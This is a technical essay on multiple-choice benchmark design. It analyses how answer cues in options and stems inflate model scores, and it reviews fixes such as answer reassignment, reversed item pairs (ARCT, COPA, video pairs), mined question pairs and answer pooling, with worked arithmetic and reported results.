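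These figures assume that the untouched items have typical cues. Their cues might be stronger than average, because an option that looks out of place is both a strong cue and hard to write a question for. It would be safer to measure $s$ directly on the untouched items, or to publish the reassigned items as a separate benchmark.

Leaving some keys unchanged isn't a problem if chance decides which ones. For example, swapping the key in a random three quarters of four-option items and keeping it in the rest is the same as drawing every key uniformly. A test-taker who follows a cue that picks the original key 60% of the time scores 13.3% on the swapped items and 60% on the others, which averages to exactly 25%.

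Editing the options after the draw reopens the problem in a different way. Suppose a writer tidies the target's wording in 20% of four-option items, and a reader can recognise the tidied text. Picking the tidied option where there is one and guessing elsewhere would score

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.25 = 40\%$$

Weakening the original answer so that it competes less with the newly assigned one can also raise choice-only accuracy above chance, because a reader who notices the change can rule that option out. Adding options that can never be the assigned answer has a similar effect. CommonsenseQA, a commonsense benchmark, added such distractors to sets of options shared between questions.

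Balepur and colleagues discuss an item in which one option stands out, and note that models can no longer answer it from the choices alone once this flaw is fixed. Such a fix is safe if it is made before the correct answer is randomly assigned.

### What the stem can give away

A benchmark can pass the choice-only test perfectly and still have stems that leak. If a team uses a uniform draw but writes new stems only for items whose key changes, about a quarter of four-option items keep their original stem and key. A model that recognises old stems and original keys perfectly would pick the original key on those items and rule it out on the rest, scoring

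$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = 50\%$$

without understanding a single question. If it spots the original key only 60% of the time, it still scores 36.7%. The choice-only test would miss this completely, because it hides the stems.

Models can often tell edited text from the original. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing no more than necessary. BERT, an early language model, distinguished the original reviews from the revised ones with 77.3% accuracy. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the dataset had one revision for each original.

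A model that could sort stems this accurately and always spot the original key would score about 39% in the example above instead of 50%. Stems are usually much shorter than film reviews and may offer fewer clues to their origin, but current models are far more capable than BERT.

Rewriting every stem removes this giveaway only if the writer treats all targets alike. For example, the prompt that Shekhar and colleagues use to set traps in exam files instructs the model to write a new question that is not related to the original answer at all. In a benchmark, that instruction would help a reader identify and eliminate the original answer, because it would be the option least related to the stem.

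A better approach is to give the writer the options, the target and the subject, but not the original stem or key. The team can then train a classifier to predict, from the new stems alone, whether the target was the original key. With four options, always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time, so only accuracy above that would suggest a leak.

Balepur and Rudinger also warn that rewritten questions can differ from the originals in ways that change how hard the task is. If the same process produces all the stems, such a change need not reveal any answers, but scores on the new benchmark may not be comparable with scores on the old one.

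### Writing every version of an item

The proof gives the average accuracy over possible draws, so accuracy on any single draw can be above or below $1/k$. A team can remove this uncertainty by writing all $k$ versions of each item, with the same options in the same order but a different correct option in each. A test-taker who sees only the options sees the same list $k$ times. If they pick the same option every time, they are right once, so their accuracy is exactly $1/k$, even on a single item.

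Ovcharov uses similar arithmetic to separate real cues from position bias. He hid the questions of 400 four-option items and moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracies for the four positions must add up to 100%, however strongly it favors one position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the correct answer first and 65.0% with it last, so it had a strong position bias. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it must also have been using the content of the options.

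When a team writes all four versions of an item, the options stay in the same positions and a different one is correct in each version. For anyone who can't see the stems, the accuracies on the four versions add up to 1 on average. If a model that sees the stems gets a higher total, the extra must come from the stems.

Kaushik and colleagues built something similar for a task with three labels. Each item is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers left the second sentence alone and rewrote the first twice, once for each of the other two labels, so that, counting the original, each second sentence appeared under all three labels.

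A classifier that saw only the second sentences of the original data got 69% right. The same kind of classifier, trained on the original and revised data together, did little better than random guessing. The combined data also included items with a rewritten second sentence, so this wasn't a pure test of the design.

They also handled failures in a way that protects the balance. They kept an item only if they had valid revisions for both of the other labels, and lost about 9% of the data as a result. The same rule for multiple-choice items would be to drop all $k$ versions if any one of them fails. This can be expensive. With the pass rates used earlier, one attempt at each stem would leave only

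$$0.95 \times 0.60^3 = 20.5\%$$

of four-option items with a complete set. Three attempts would raise that to 82%, if each attempt has the same chance of passing.

Having every version of a question also allows stricter scoring. Elazar and colleagues propose giving credit only if a model answers every version correctly. They tested this on pairs such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___" and the same sentence with "the brown suitcase is too ___" at the end. Both sentences have the options "large" and "small".

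On the WinoGrande pairs, the language model ALBERT-base answered 52.8% of the individual sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 7.6% of the pairs. These figures imply that it chose the same word for both sentences in about 90% of the pairs, so its answers hardly depended on what differed between them. The single-sentence score alone could not show this, because independent random guesses would score about the same on single sentences (50%) but get 25% of the pairs right.

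Someone who guesses independently on four versions of a four-option item has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for an existing method that scores an item as correct only if the model finds the answer in every rotation of the options. The paper also gives a formula for matching several questions to a shared list when each option can be used only once. With four questions and four options, the chance of guessing every match correctly is 1 in 24. The chance would be the same if a model saw all four versions together and knew that each had a different answer, so it's better to present them separately.

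When a team trains a classifier, it should put all versions of an item in the same subset, as with the rewritten *COPA* items. No version should appear as a worked example in the prompt for another.

### How precisely a retest can measure chance

If a team publishes only one version of each item, the final choice-only test will rarely come out at exactly $1/k$. For 500 four-option items, the standard error of a true 25% accuracy is

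$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{500}} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 percentage points. Scores between roughly 21% and 29% are therefore compatible with chance. The 28.9% that a test-taker could get by reversing a forced swap sits right at the edge of that range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a leak of that size, a team would need about 1,000 items, and to detect a leak of one point it would need nearly 15,000.

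A trained classifier needs some of the items for training, which leaves fewer for testing. If it is trained on half of the 500 and tested on the other half, the standard error rises to 2.7 points. Rotating the training and test portions, as Brown and colleagues did, avoids most of this increase.

Gardner and colleagues use a standard test that divides the difference between observed accuracy and chance by the standard error. They check only for accuracy above chance because their model of bias can't produce lower values. After reassigning answers, a team should also check for accuracy below chance, since a score well below it may indicate a reverse cue.

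It should also correct for the number of cues it tests. If it checks the longest option, the shortest option, hedged wording and a hundred other rules, a few will appear to predict the correct answer by chance. Gardner and colleagues had the same problem with 28,000 different words in one dataset, so they required much stronger evidence for each word.

A small sample can miss a small effect, as Ovcharov's results show. With 400 items, nine of his models seemed to be at chance. In the same test on 8,128 items, one of the nine, DeepSeek R1, scored 1.5 points more than its preference for certain answer positions could explain (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). The models' scores on the 400 items had also shifted together, by about one point on average, because every model had answered the same items. Testing many models on one small set therefore can't make up for having too few items.

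## Experiments on benchmarks rebuilt so that the other answer is correct

The proof covers test-takers who see only the options. It doesn't establish how far a model's ordinary score will fall on a rebuilt benchmark, because that depends on how much the model relied on choice-only cues. The closest evidence comes from researchers who built pairs of items with the same two options but opposite correct answers. They kept both versions of each item instead of choosing the correct answer at random.

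### An argument task on which BERT fell to chance

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) tests whether a model can find the warrant, or unstated assumption, behind an argument. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants. The reason supports the claim under one warrant and counts against it under the other. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the distractor is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

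Guessing scores 50% on this task, and only one system in a 2018 competition scored above 60%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao trained BERT on the task 20 times from different random starting points, and the best run reached 77%. People with no training in the task averaged 79.8%. Niven and Kao doubted BERT's result because the task requires world knowledge that nobody had supplied to the model.

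They found that single words in the warrants gave answers away, above all "not". It appears in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and that warrant is the key in 61% of those. The cue is weaker in the test set, though. There, picking the warrant with "not" where only one has it, and guessing elsewhere, would score

$$0.77 \times 0.52 + 0.23 \times 0.50 = 51.5\%$$

so BERT must have used much more than this one word. Niven and Kao list other cues, such as "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", and they found that BERT leaned on "not" less than simpler models did.

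When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, with no claim or reason, its best run scored 71%. They attribute four of the other six points to adding the reason and two to adding the claim. This breakdown is unreliable because it compares only the best runs. In the median run, adding either the reason or the claim to the warrants made BERT worse.

The rebuilt test set gives firmer evidence. The design of ARCT makes reversal easy, because the distractor already supports the opposite claim. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the reason stays the same, then "All other search engines redirect to Google" is the correct warrant. Most of the opposite claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the rest. Niven and Kao combined the reversed items with the originals, trained BERT on original items only, and tested it on the combined set.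 (One table caption implies that they reversed the training items as well, but the text and a footnote contradict it.)

| What BERT sees | Original test, median run | Original test, best run | Combined test, median run | Combined test, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
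| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 51.8% |

The design forces the second and third rows to about 50%, since the reason and the warrants are identical in both versions. The informative result is in the first row, where BERT's input included the claim. The claim is enough to distinguish the two versions, but BERT still scored barely above chance.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result is consistent with that, but also with a model that understood the original arguments and overlooked the negation in the claim. Such a model would choose the same warrant for both versions and get exactly one right. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* raises this possibility, citing other evidence that BERT is insensitive to negation. The warrants-only scores make cues the more likely explanation for most of the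 77%, but the fall to 50% alone doesn't rule out the other explanation. A reassigned benchmark has the same weakness if its new stems differ from the old ones only by a "not".

Niven and Kao report in a footnote that BERT scored above chance on the combined test when they added reversed items to its training data. They attribute this to patterns linking words in the claim to words in the warrant. Some pairings of stem and option can therefore still be more common among correct answers, and a choice-only test would not detect this.

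*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced ARCT, had reported trying the same reversal two years earlier. Adding reversed items to the training set, which doubled its size, left the neural models unable to beat a random guess. The researchers took this as a sign that looking at words and phrases couldn't solve the task. They had left the test set unchanged, so they couldn't see that word cues were already helping models on it.

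These results come from a 2018 model and are little evidence of how current models would perform. Niven and Kao urged others to adopt the combined set as the standard, but the original is still in use. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks, takes its warrant items from the original release. Its main results average scores on those items with scores on four other reasoning tasks, so they don't show how well GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, picks warrants. Nobody appears to have published a current model's score on the reversed items.

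The great strength of the ARCT experiment as a test of answer reassignment is that it changes the test set but leaves the options and the training data unchanged. Most benchmarks would not allow such simple edits, however. Negating the claim works only because every ARCT distractor was written to support the opposite conclusion. Negating a biology exam question would not make an ordinary distractor the correct answer.

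### Balanced training data for COPA

There was no such shortcut for balancing *COPA*, so people had to write the new premises one by one. That makes the edits closer to answer reassignment than those in ARCT. Unlike the ARCT experiment, however, the COPA experiment changed the training data and kept the original test set of 500 items.

Their guidelines for writers address several ways a rewritten stem can leak the answer. The new premise had to share as many words as possible with the old one and match its length and style. It also had to share few words with the options and have no direct association with the correct one. Some changes were subtle, such as replacing "I received a package in the mail" with "I received someone's package in the mail", which changes the likelier effect from "The package triggered my curiosity" to "I took the package to the post office". Crowdworkers disagreed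 about this item and agreed less about the new items in general. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect, was 0.973 for the original sample and 0.798 for the balanced one.

The cues in COPA were weaker than those in ARCT. RoBERTa, trained on the options without the premise, scored 59.6%, where chance is 50%. As in ARCT, some of the signal came from very common words. For example, when only one option contained "the", that option was wrong 61% of the time.

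To see whether models relied on such cues, the researchers split the test set in two. The "easy" part contains the 190 items that the options-only model got right in all three of its training runs, and the "hard" part contains the other 310. These labels are rough, since a model with no useful cues would get some items right all three times by luck. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on the original items, on a half-size version of the balanced set with as many items as the original, and on the full balanced set. Each score is an average over three runs.

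| Model | Training items | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Training on balanced data nearly closed the gap between easy and hard items. For BERT, the gap shrank from 12 points to 4 with the same number of training items, and to almost nothing with twice as many. One would expect this if the original training data had taught BERT to use the cues and the balanced data had not.

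The researchers also report that balanced training improved scores on hard items, but the evidence for this is weaker. With equal amounts of data, RoBERTa gained 0.1 points on these items and BERT gained 0.9, while scores varied by two to three points between runs. RoBERTa gained more only when trained on 1,000 items, so that gain may come more from the extra data than from the balance. In a later replication, *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) found that balanced training raised RoBERTa's score on hard items from 83.9% to 88.1%, but the balanced set again had twice as many items, so the extra data may explain this gain too.

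Neither model collapsed. BERT lost about two points overall, whereas on ARCT it had lost everything above chance. The researchers suggest that *COPA* is easier, since a program that only counts how often words occur together in a large body of text can score about 71% on it. The two experiments also differed in where the cues were removed. For *COPA*, BERT was trained on data without cues and tested on data that still had them, while the ARCT experiment did the reverse.

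The ARCT setup is the relevant one for repairing a benchmark. The balanced *COPA* results can't replace it because that study didn't test any model on a set of rewritten items. They therefore don't show how much a reassigned *COPA* would have lowered BERT's accuracy.

Later models soon made the original test too easy to be very useful. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) reports near-perfect accuracy for Llama 2 70B when given four worked examples, and notes that the model may have seen the test items in training. The new premises belong to the training half of *COPA*, so this test result doesn't cover them.

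### A cue that balancing left in place

Models trained on the balanced items still used another shortcut. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, suspected that models were picking whichever option was closest in meaning to the premise. A program that always picked that option scored 66.8%, not far below BERT's 69.5% in their experiments. When they added the premise itself as a third option, which can't be its own cause or effect, BERT's accuracy fell to 11.6%. Adding a random wrong option instead lowered it only to 59.3%.

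Training on the balanced items widened the gap between those two conditions for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, most of all for ALBERT (from 14.7 to 25.2 points), and narrowed it slightly for DeBERTa, the newest of the four. Han and Wang suggest that models may learn the similarity shortcut more readily when each pair of options appears twice. It makes sense that a model would use this shortcut, because once the options carry no information by themselves, it has to use the fit between option and premise, and similarity of meaning is the easiest measure of fit.

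They then built a test, BCOPA-CE, that blocks this shortcut as well. For each of the 500 test premises, they kept the correct option and wrote a new one that answers the opposite question. With the premise "The accident was my fault", the options are "I felt guilty", which is an effect, and "I was absent-minded", which is a cause. Each premise appears once with a question about its cause and once with a question about its effect, for 1,000 items in total. Both options suit the premise, so a model has to use the question to choose between them.

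| Model | Original *COPA* test | BCOPA-CE, original training | BCOPA-CE, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa | 86.3% | 73.0% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT | 88.0% | 80.5% | 71.4% |
| DeBERTa | 91.6% | 72.3% | 69.8% |

All four models scored lower on the new test, and balanced training made every score worse. The drop from the first column doesn't only reflect reliance on choice-only cues, because the new items also require models to distinguish causes from effects. The original test rarely required this, since its distractors often had little to do with the premise. Models could learn some of this skill. When Han and Wang added a penalty during training for preferring either option under the wrong question, DeBERTa's score rose from 72.3% to 86.3%.

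In BCOPA-CE, changing one word of the stem, from "cause" to "effect", reverses the correct answer. This works only because someone wrote a new option first, and under answer reassignment no new option can be written after the draw. BCOPA-CE might also leave a cue of its own. If causes and effects tend to be worded differently, a reader who saw the word "cause" and the two options, but not the premise, could do better than 50%.

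### Two videos for one question

A more recent benchmark reverses the answer without changing any text. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents about 55,000 multiple-choice questions about short videos from nine sources, including first-person footage, recordings of robots and tests of intuitive physics. Every question appears twice with the same options, paired with two videos that look nearly the same but have opposite answers. In an invented example, a hand puts a cup on a table in one video and picks it up in the other.

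A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, as in the scoring that Elazar and colleagues proposed for sentence pairs. Suppose a model that ignores the video picks the first option with probability $g$. Its chance of getting both members of the pair right is

$$g(1-g) \le \frac{1}{4}$$

A model that ignores the videos reaches 25% only by choosing at random. If it always picks the same option, it scores zero, although its ordinary accuracy would be 50%. The same is true of a model that uses only what the videos have in common.

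People scored 92.9% under this rule, and the best open model in the 2025 paper scored 40.2%. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the 40.2% as accuracy close to the guessing rate, which can be misleading. A model with that pair score could have answered up to 70% of the individual questions correctly, if it got one question right in every pair it failed.

The score also doesn't translate directly into the share of pairs that the model could tell apart. If it guessed independently whenever it couldn't see the difference, the share $s$ would satisfy

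$$s + \frac{1-s}{4} = 0.402$$

which gives about 20%. If it instead gave the same answer to both videos in those cases, it would earn nothing from them, and the share would be the full 40.2%. For people, the two assumptions give nearly the same figure, 91% or 93%.

*TimeBlind* (February 2026) tests newer models on a similar design, using 600 pairs of videos that show the same things and differ only in how events unfold over time. The best of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, distinguished the two videos in 48.2% of pairs, compared with 98.2% for people. Stronger models have appeared since. *TimeBlind*'s questions differ from those of Krojer and colleagues, so comparing model scores on the two benchmarks doesn't measure progress.

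For visual benchmarks, this approach could replace the rewriting step in answer reassignment. A team would keep the question and options and look for another image or video that makes a different option correct. Nobody has to write a new stem, so the wording can't reveal that an item was changed. A text-only model like the one Brown and colleagues trained would gain nothing, because it would see the same text with each answer equally often. Finding the second video is difficult. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* explains that the pairs were matched automatically from existing datasets, which takes a large stock of similar footage. Finding a second X-ray that differs from the first only in the diagnosis would be much harder.

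Scoring in pairs also works for text items, but with more than two options it no longer rules out every gain from cues. Take a four-option item and a second version with a forced swap to a randomly drawn distractor. Random guessing gets both right 1 time in 16, or 6.3%. A reader who always recognises the original key could pick it half the time and otherwise guess among the other three options. That reader would get both right with probability

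$$\frac{1}{2} \times \left(\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{1}{12}$$

or 8.3%. The gain is only two points even with perfect recognition of the old key, and a reader who always picked that key would score zero.

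## Question pairs that share their options, collected from existing data

Writing new stems by hand is slow, and finding a matching second video is hard. Existing benchmarks contain some questions whose answers would work as distractors for each other, so a program can search for these pairs without changing either stem.

### Mining pairs from six datasets

Balepur and Rudinger searched 7,611 items from six datasets of commonsense and science questions. They treated each item as a node in a graph and connected two items if the key of each meant nearly the same as a distractor of the other. To compare meanings, they converted each option into a vector and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Requiring identical text would have missed matches like "rain" and "rainfall".

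An edge means that each question's key is a plausible wrong answer to the other question, because an item writer has already used that key, or a close synonym, as a wrong answer there. The program then gives both questions the two keys as their only options. Balepur and colleagues print one such pair in their 2025 paper on multiple-choice evaluation. The options are "the sun" and "rain", and the stems are "Some aerosols can decrease temperatures by blocking what?" and "Which of the following increases moisture?" As with WinoGrande's twins, a model that always prefers one option gets exactly one of the two questions right.

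An item can have edges to several others. To use each question only once, Balepur and Rudinger took a maximum matching, the largest set of edges in which no two share a node. It contained 410 pairs, or 820 two-option items. Both options in every item were originally written as correct answers, so a reader can't exploit differences in how people write keys and distractors.

Three doctoral students compared 50 of the mined distractors with keys drawn at random from the same dataset, and all three found the mined distractors significantly more plausible. One question asked for the most diverse and abundant organisms on Earth, and the candidate distractors were "coelenterates" and "mild heating process".

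The search worked much better on some datasets than on others:

| Dataset | Items searched | Items in the pairs | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 377 | 31% |
| QASC | 926 | 285 | 31% |
| ARC | 1,172 | 79 | 7% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 22 | 4% |
| Social IQA | 1,954 | 53 | 3% |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 4 | 0.2% |

Unlike short answers, long ones rarely recur across questions. CommonsenseQA's answers average 1.5 words or word pieces. PIQA's questions are about how to achieve everyday goals, and the options are often whole sentences, such as an instruction to clean water outdoors with coffee filters.

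### Being able to use a cue and using it

Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 models from six families (LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi). When given only the options from the original items, the models often beat random guessing. In the main test, Balepur and Rudinger also gave the models the stems, and compared how the models ranked by accuracy on the original items with how they ranked on the pairs.

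The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so these values correspond to about four and three swapped pairs.

A model that relied on choice-only cues much more than the other models did should drop in the second ranking, because the cues don't help there. No model dropped markedly. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that these models' ranks aren't mainly due to choice-only cues, and that a model's ability to guess from the options alone doesn't show that it does so when it can read the question.

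Choice-only accuracy measures how well a model can answer from the options alone, not whether it relies on them when it also sees the question. A student who could guess that the longest option is correct doesn't need to if she knows the answer. When the longest option is also the one she knows to be correct, you can't tell from her score whether she guessed. To find out, a test has to include items where the cue and the knowledge point to different options.

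*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) ran such a test on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers took items that a model labelled correctly without the context sentence, then edited the context so that a different label became correct. Models trained on items with the context included could still follow it, even when a strong cue favoured the original label.

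That result came from one model, RoBERTa-base, on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on complete items may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Each model therefore has to be tested for the cue in question.

Stable rankings are a weak test of this because they can occur even when every model uses the same cue. Suppose three models know the answers to 40%, 60% and 80% of a set of four-option items, and on the rest each follows a cue that is right 60% of the time. On two-option pairs, the cue is right only half the time, but the models' ranking stays the same.

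| Answers known | Original items, following the cue | Original items, guessing instead | Two-option pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76% | 55% | 70% |
| 60% | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 92% | 85% | 90% |

The cue inflates the original scores by 7 to 21 points but doesn't change the models' ranking (Kendall's tau is 1). The ranking would change only if some models relied on cues much more than others of similar ability. Balepur and Rudinger also found that models with higher scores on complete items tended to do better when given only the options, which would help keep the ranking stable even if every model used cues.

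The pairs also come largely from datasets where they are less needed. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) trained RoBERTa-Large on the options alone. On PIQA it scored 73.5%, where chance is 50%, and adding the goal raised this only to 79.5%. On CommonsenseQA it scored 21.8%, where chance is 20%. Nearly half of the mined items come from CommonsenseQA, where this classifier detected almost no cue, and only four come from PIQA, where it detected a strong one.

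Reducing every item to two options raises chance accuracy to 50%, so accuracy on the pairs isn't comparable with accuracy on the original items. Balepur and Rudinger checked whether this affected the ranking by testing the same 820 questions with all their original options, and found the order similarly consistent. This supports the ranking but doesn't show how much the original scores were inflated.

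The models are also old base models, with no training in following instructions. Balepur and colleagues note in their 2025 study of reasoning models that choice-only scores have since risen.

In the more recent *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 12 benchmarks. The ranking stayed the same when they removed the items that met their narrow definition of a shortcut. However, it also stayed the same when they removed the same number of items at random, and no model's accuracy changed by more than half a point, so the check was unlikely to detect a problem.

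Their comparison of items with and without shortcuts is more informative. If shortcuts raised scores much, items with shortcuts should be easier, but the ten models averaged about 77% on both groups. The gap between the groups varied widely across benchmarks. On SuperGPQA, the models scored 53% on items with shortcuts and 47% on the rest, while on TruthfulQA they scored 60% and 78%. Items with shortcuts may be harder for other reasons, which would mask any help the shortcuts gave.

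With mined pairs, researchers can count how often a model picks the same option under both stems, which is a more direct test than comparing ranks. ALBERT-base picked the same option on about 90% of the WinoGrande pairs.

Even that count would miss cues in how well a stem and an option fit together. Branco and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the balanced version of ARCT, the argument task that Niven and Kao rebuilt with reversed claims. Without the claim, it scored 50.0%, as the design requires. With the claim and the warrants but no reason, it scored 78.5%, close to the 83.1% it reached when the reason was included. A mined pair could have the same weakness, because each stem's author wrote it to go with its own key.

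### CommonsenseQA's three questions for each set of answers

CommonsenseQA probably supplied so many pairs partly because its makers wrote questions in groups that share answers. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, started from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts joined by relations such as "is located at". They took a source concept, for example "river", and three target concepts with the same relation to it, here "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A crowdworker saw all three and wrote a question for each, so that only that target was correct:

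- For "waterfall", where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day.
- For "bridge", where you could stand to see water falling without getting wet.
- For "valley", where you are if you are crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body.

Workers were also instructed to avoid words closely tied to the answer, such as "open" when the answer was "door". If the questions had only these three options, they would form a complete set of versions, and anyone who couldn't see the stems would get exactly one in three right on average.

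To make the questions harder, workers then added two more distractors to each one, the first chosen from ConceptNet and the second made up. The waterfall question got "pebble" and "mountain", which are not correct for any of the three questions. A reader who could always spot both additions would score 33.3% by guessing among the rest, instead of 20%, and one who could spot only the made-up distractor would score 25%.

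Quality control disturbed the balance further, because only 12,247 of the 16,242 questions that workers wrote made it into the dataset. If the losses were independent, about 43% of the groups of three are still complete.

Despite all this, Branco and colleagues found very little that a classifier could use. Without the questions, RoBERTa scored 21.8% and COMET(BART), a language model with extra training on a commonsense knowledge graph, scored 18.4%. With the questions, they scored 73.8% and 72.7%. On the 1,221 development items, the standard error at chance is about 1.1 points, so both choice-only scores are consistent with chance accuracy of 20%. Taken at face value, RoBERTa's score matches that of a reader who guesses but can rule out both added distractors in about one item in seven.

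The same two classifiers did well on PIQA from the options alone, so they could learn such cues. But on ARC without the question, COMET(BART) scored 34.4% and RoBERTa only 24.5%, about chance, so a stronger classifier might do better on CommonsenseQA too.

A classifier could also exploit the options shared between training and test questions, though neither of these two seems to have done so. The main version of the dataset randomly assigns 80% of questions to the training set and the rest to the development and test sets. The other questions in a test item's group are therefore usually in the training data, with the same three targets among their options.

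A program could look up these related questions, discard the two distractors that don't recur, and rule out any target that has already been a key. If every group were complete, both related questions would be in the training data 64% of the time, one of them 32% of the time, and neither 4% of the time. The program would score

$$0.64 \times 1 + 0.32 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0.04 \times \frac{1}{5} \approx 81\%$$

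without reading a question. Allowing for the questions lost in quality control lowers this to about 63%.

Talmor and colleagues found that the random split made the task harder for their trained models. BERT-Large scored 55.9% on it, and 63.6% on a split that kept all questions about the same source concept together. They suggest that models memorised an answer for a concept and repeated it on related questions that had a different answer. That would be the opposite of the lookup strategy, and keeping related questions together prevents both.

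### Reusing every answer as a distractor

A program can also balance the options of a whole dataset by reusing correct answers as distractors for other questions. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) did this for 290,000 questions about film stills. Each answer appears four times, once as the correct option and three times as a distractor. An algorithm picks distractors that are relevant to the question but differ in meaning from the correct answer, since a close paraphrase would also be correct.

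BERT, trained on the four options alone, scored 27.7%, where chance is 25%. The test set holds about one eleventh of the data, or roughly 26,000 questions, so luck can't explain the difference. BERT probably beat chance because the design balances each text across the dataset but not within each list. The algorithm chose the other three options for how they relate to the key, so a model may be able to recognise the key from that relation. A mined pair avoids this because the same list appears with both keys.

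Adding the question, but not the picture, raised BERT's score to 53.9%. Balancing the options hadn't stopped the model from using the text to match answers to questions.

### Answer pooling

In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues proposed answer pooling, in which several questions draw on one long list of options. A program takes $N$ questions about the same passage, image or topic and merges all their options into a pool of $M$. The model must assign an option to every question and may use each option only once. With five four-option questions, the pool has 20 options, and the chance of guessing every assignment correctly is

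$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!} = \frac{15!}{20!} \approx 0.00000054$$

compared with about 0.001 for five separate items. The chance of guessing any single question falls from 25% to 5%.

The correct answer to each question is still in the list. Eltahir and colleagues reason that a model that recognises it should score the same in both formats, provided no other option in the pool also fits. They call the difference between ordinary and pooled accuracy the "elimination credit", meaning the points a model earned by ruling out a question's own distractors. All 18 models lost accuracy on every benchmark they took. These are some of the results on QuALITY, which asks questions about long articles:

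| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 87.3% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 points |

Pooling also changed some ranks. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3-8B fell from fourth of nine models to last. Models with similar scores under one format can therefore swap places under another. A ranking test may miss this if its models' scores are far apart.

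When Eltahir and colleagues replaced every distractor in the QuALITY pools with a correct answer from another group, five models averaged 84.2%, compared with 59.6% on the normal pools and 75.8% on multiple choice. The length of the list therefore doesn't explain the losses on the normal pools. Every option was now the right answer to some question, so keys and distractors no longer differed in style, but the distractors had become easy to dismiss. Similarly, BERT-Large's score rose from 55.9% to 92.3% when Talmor and colleagues replaced CommonsenseQA's distractors with random concepts. Balanced options make a useful test only if they are also plausible.

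Ambiguity accounts for part of the drop, since an option written for one question may also answer another. Screening models flagged this in 113 of 1,500 QuALITY questions. Another part arises because guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options. If Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.5% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed at random on the rest, it would score 70.4% with four options and 62.5% with 20. This difference accounts for about 8 of the 24 points it lost.

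If someone can recognise keys by their style but can't see the questions, pooling removes most of their advantage. Suppose they spot all five keys in a pool of 20 options. They still don't know which key belongs to which question, so assigning the keys at random gets one of the five right on average, or 20%, and all five right one time in 120. The same skill would score 100% on ordinary items. The 20% is still four times the 5% expected from blind guessing, because they can rule out the 15 options that are never correct.

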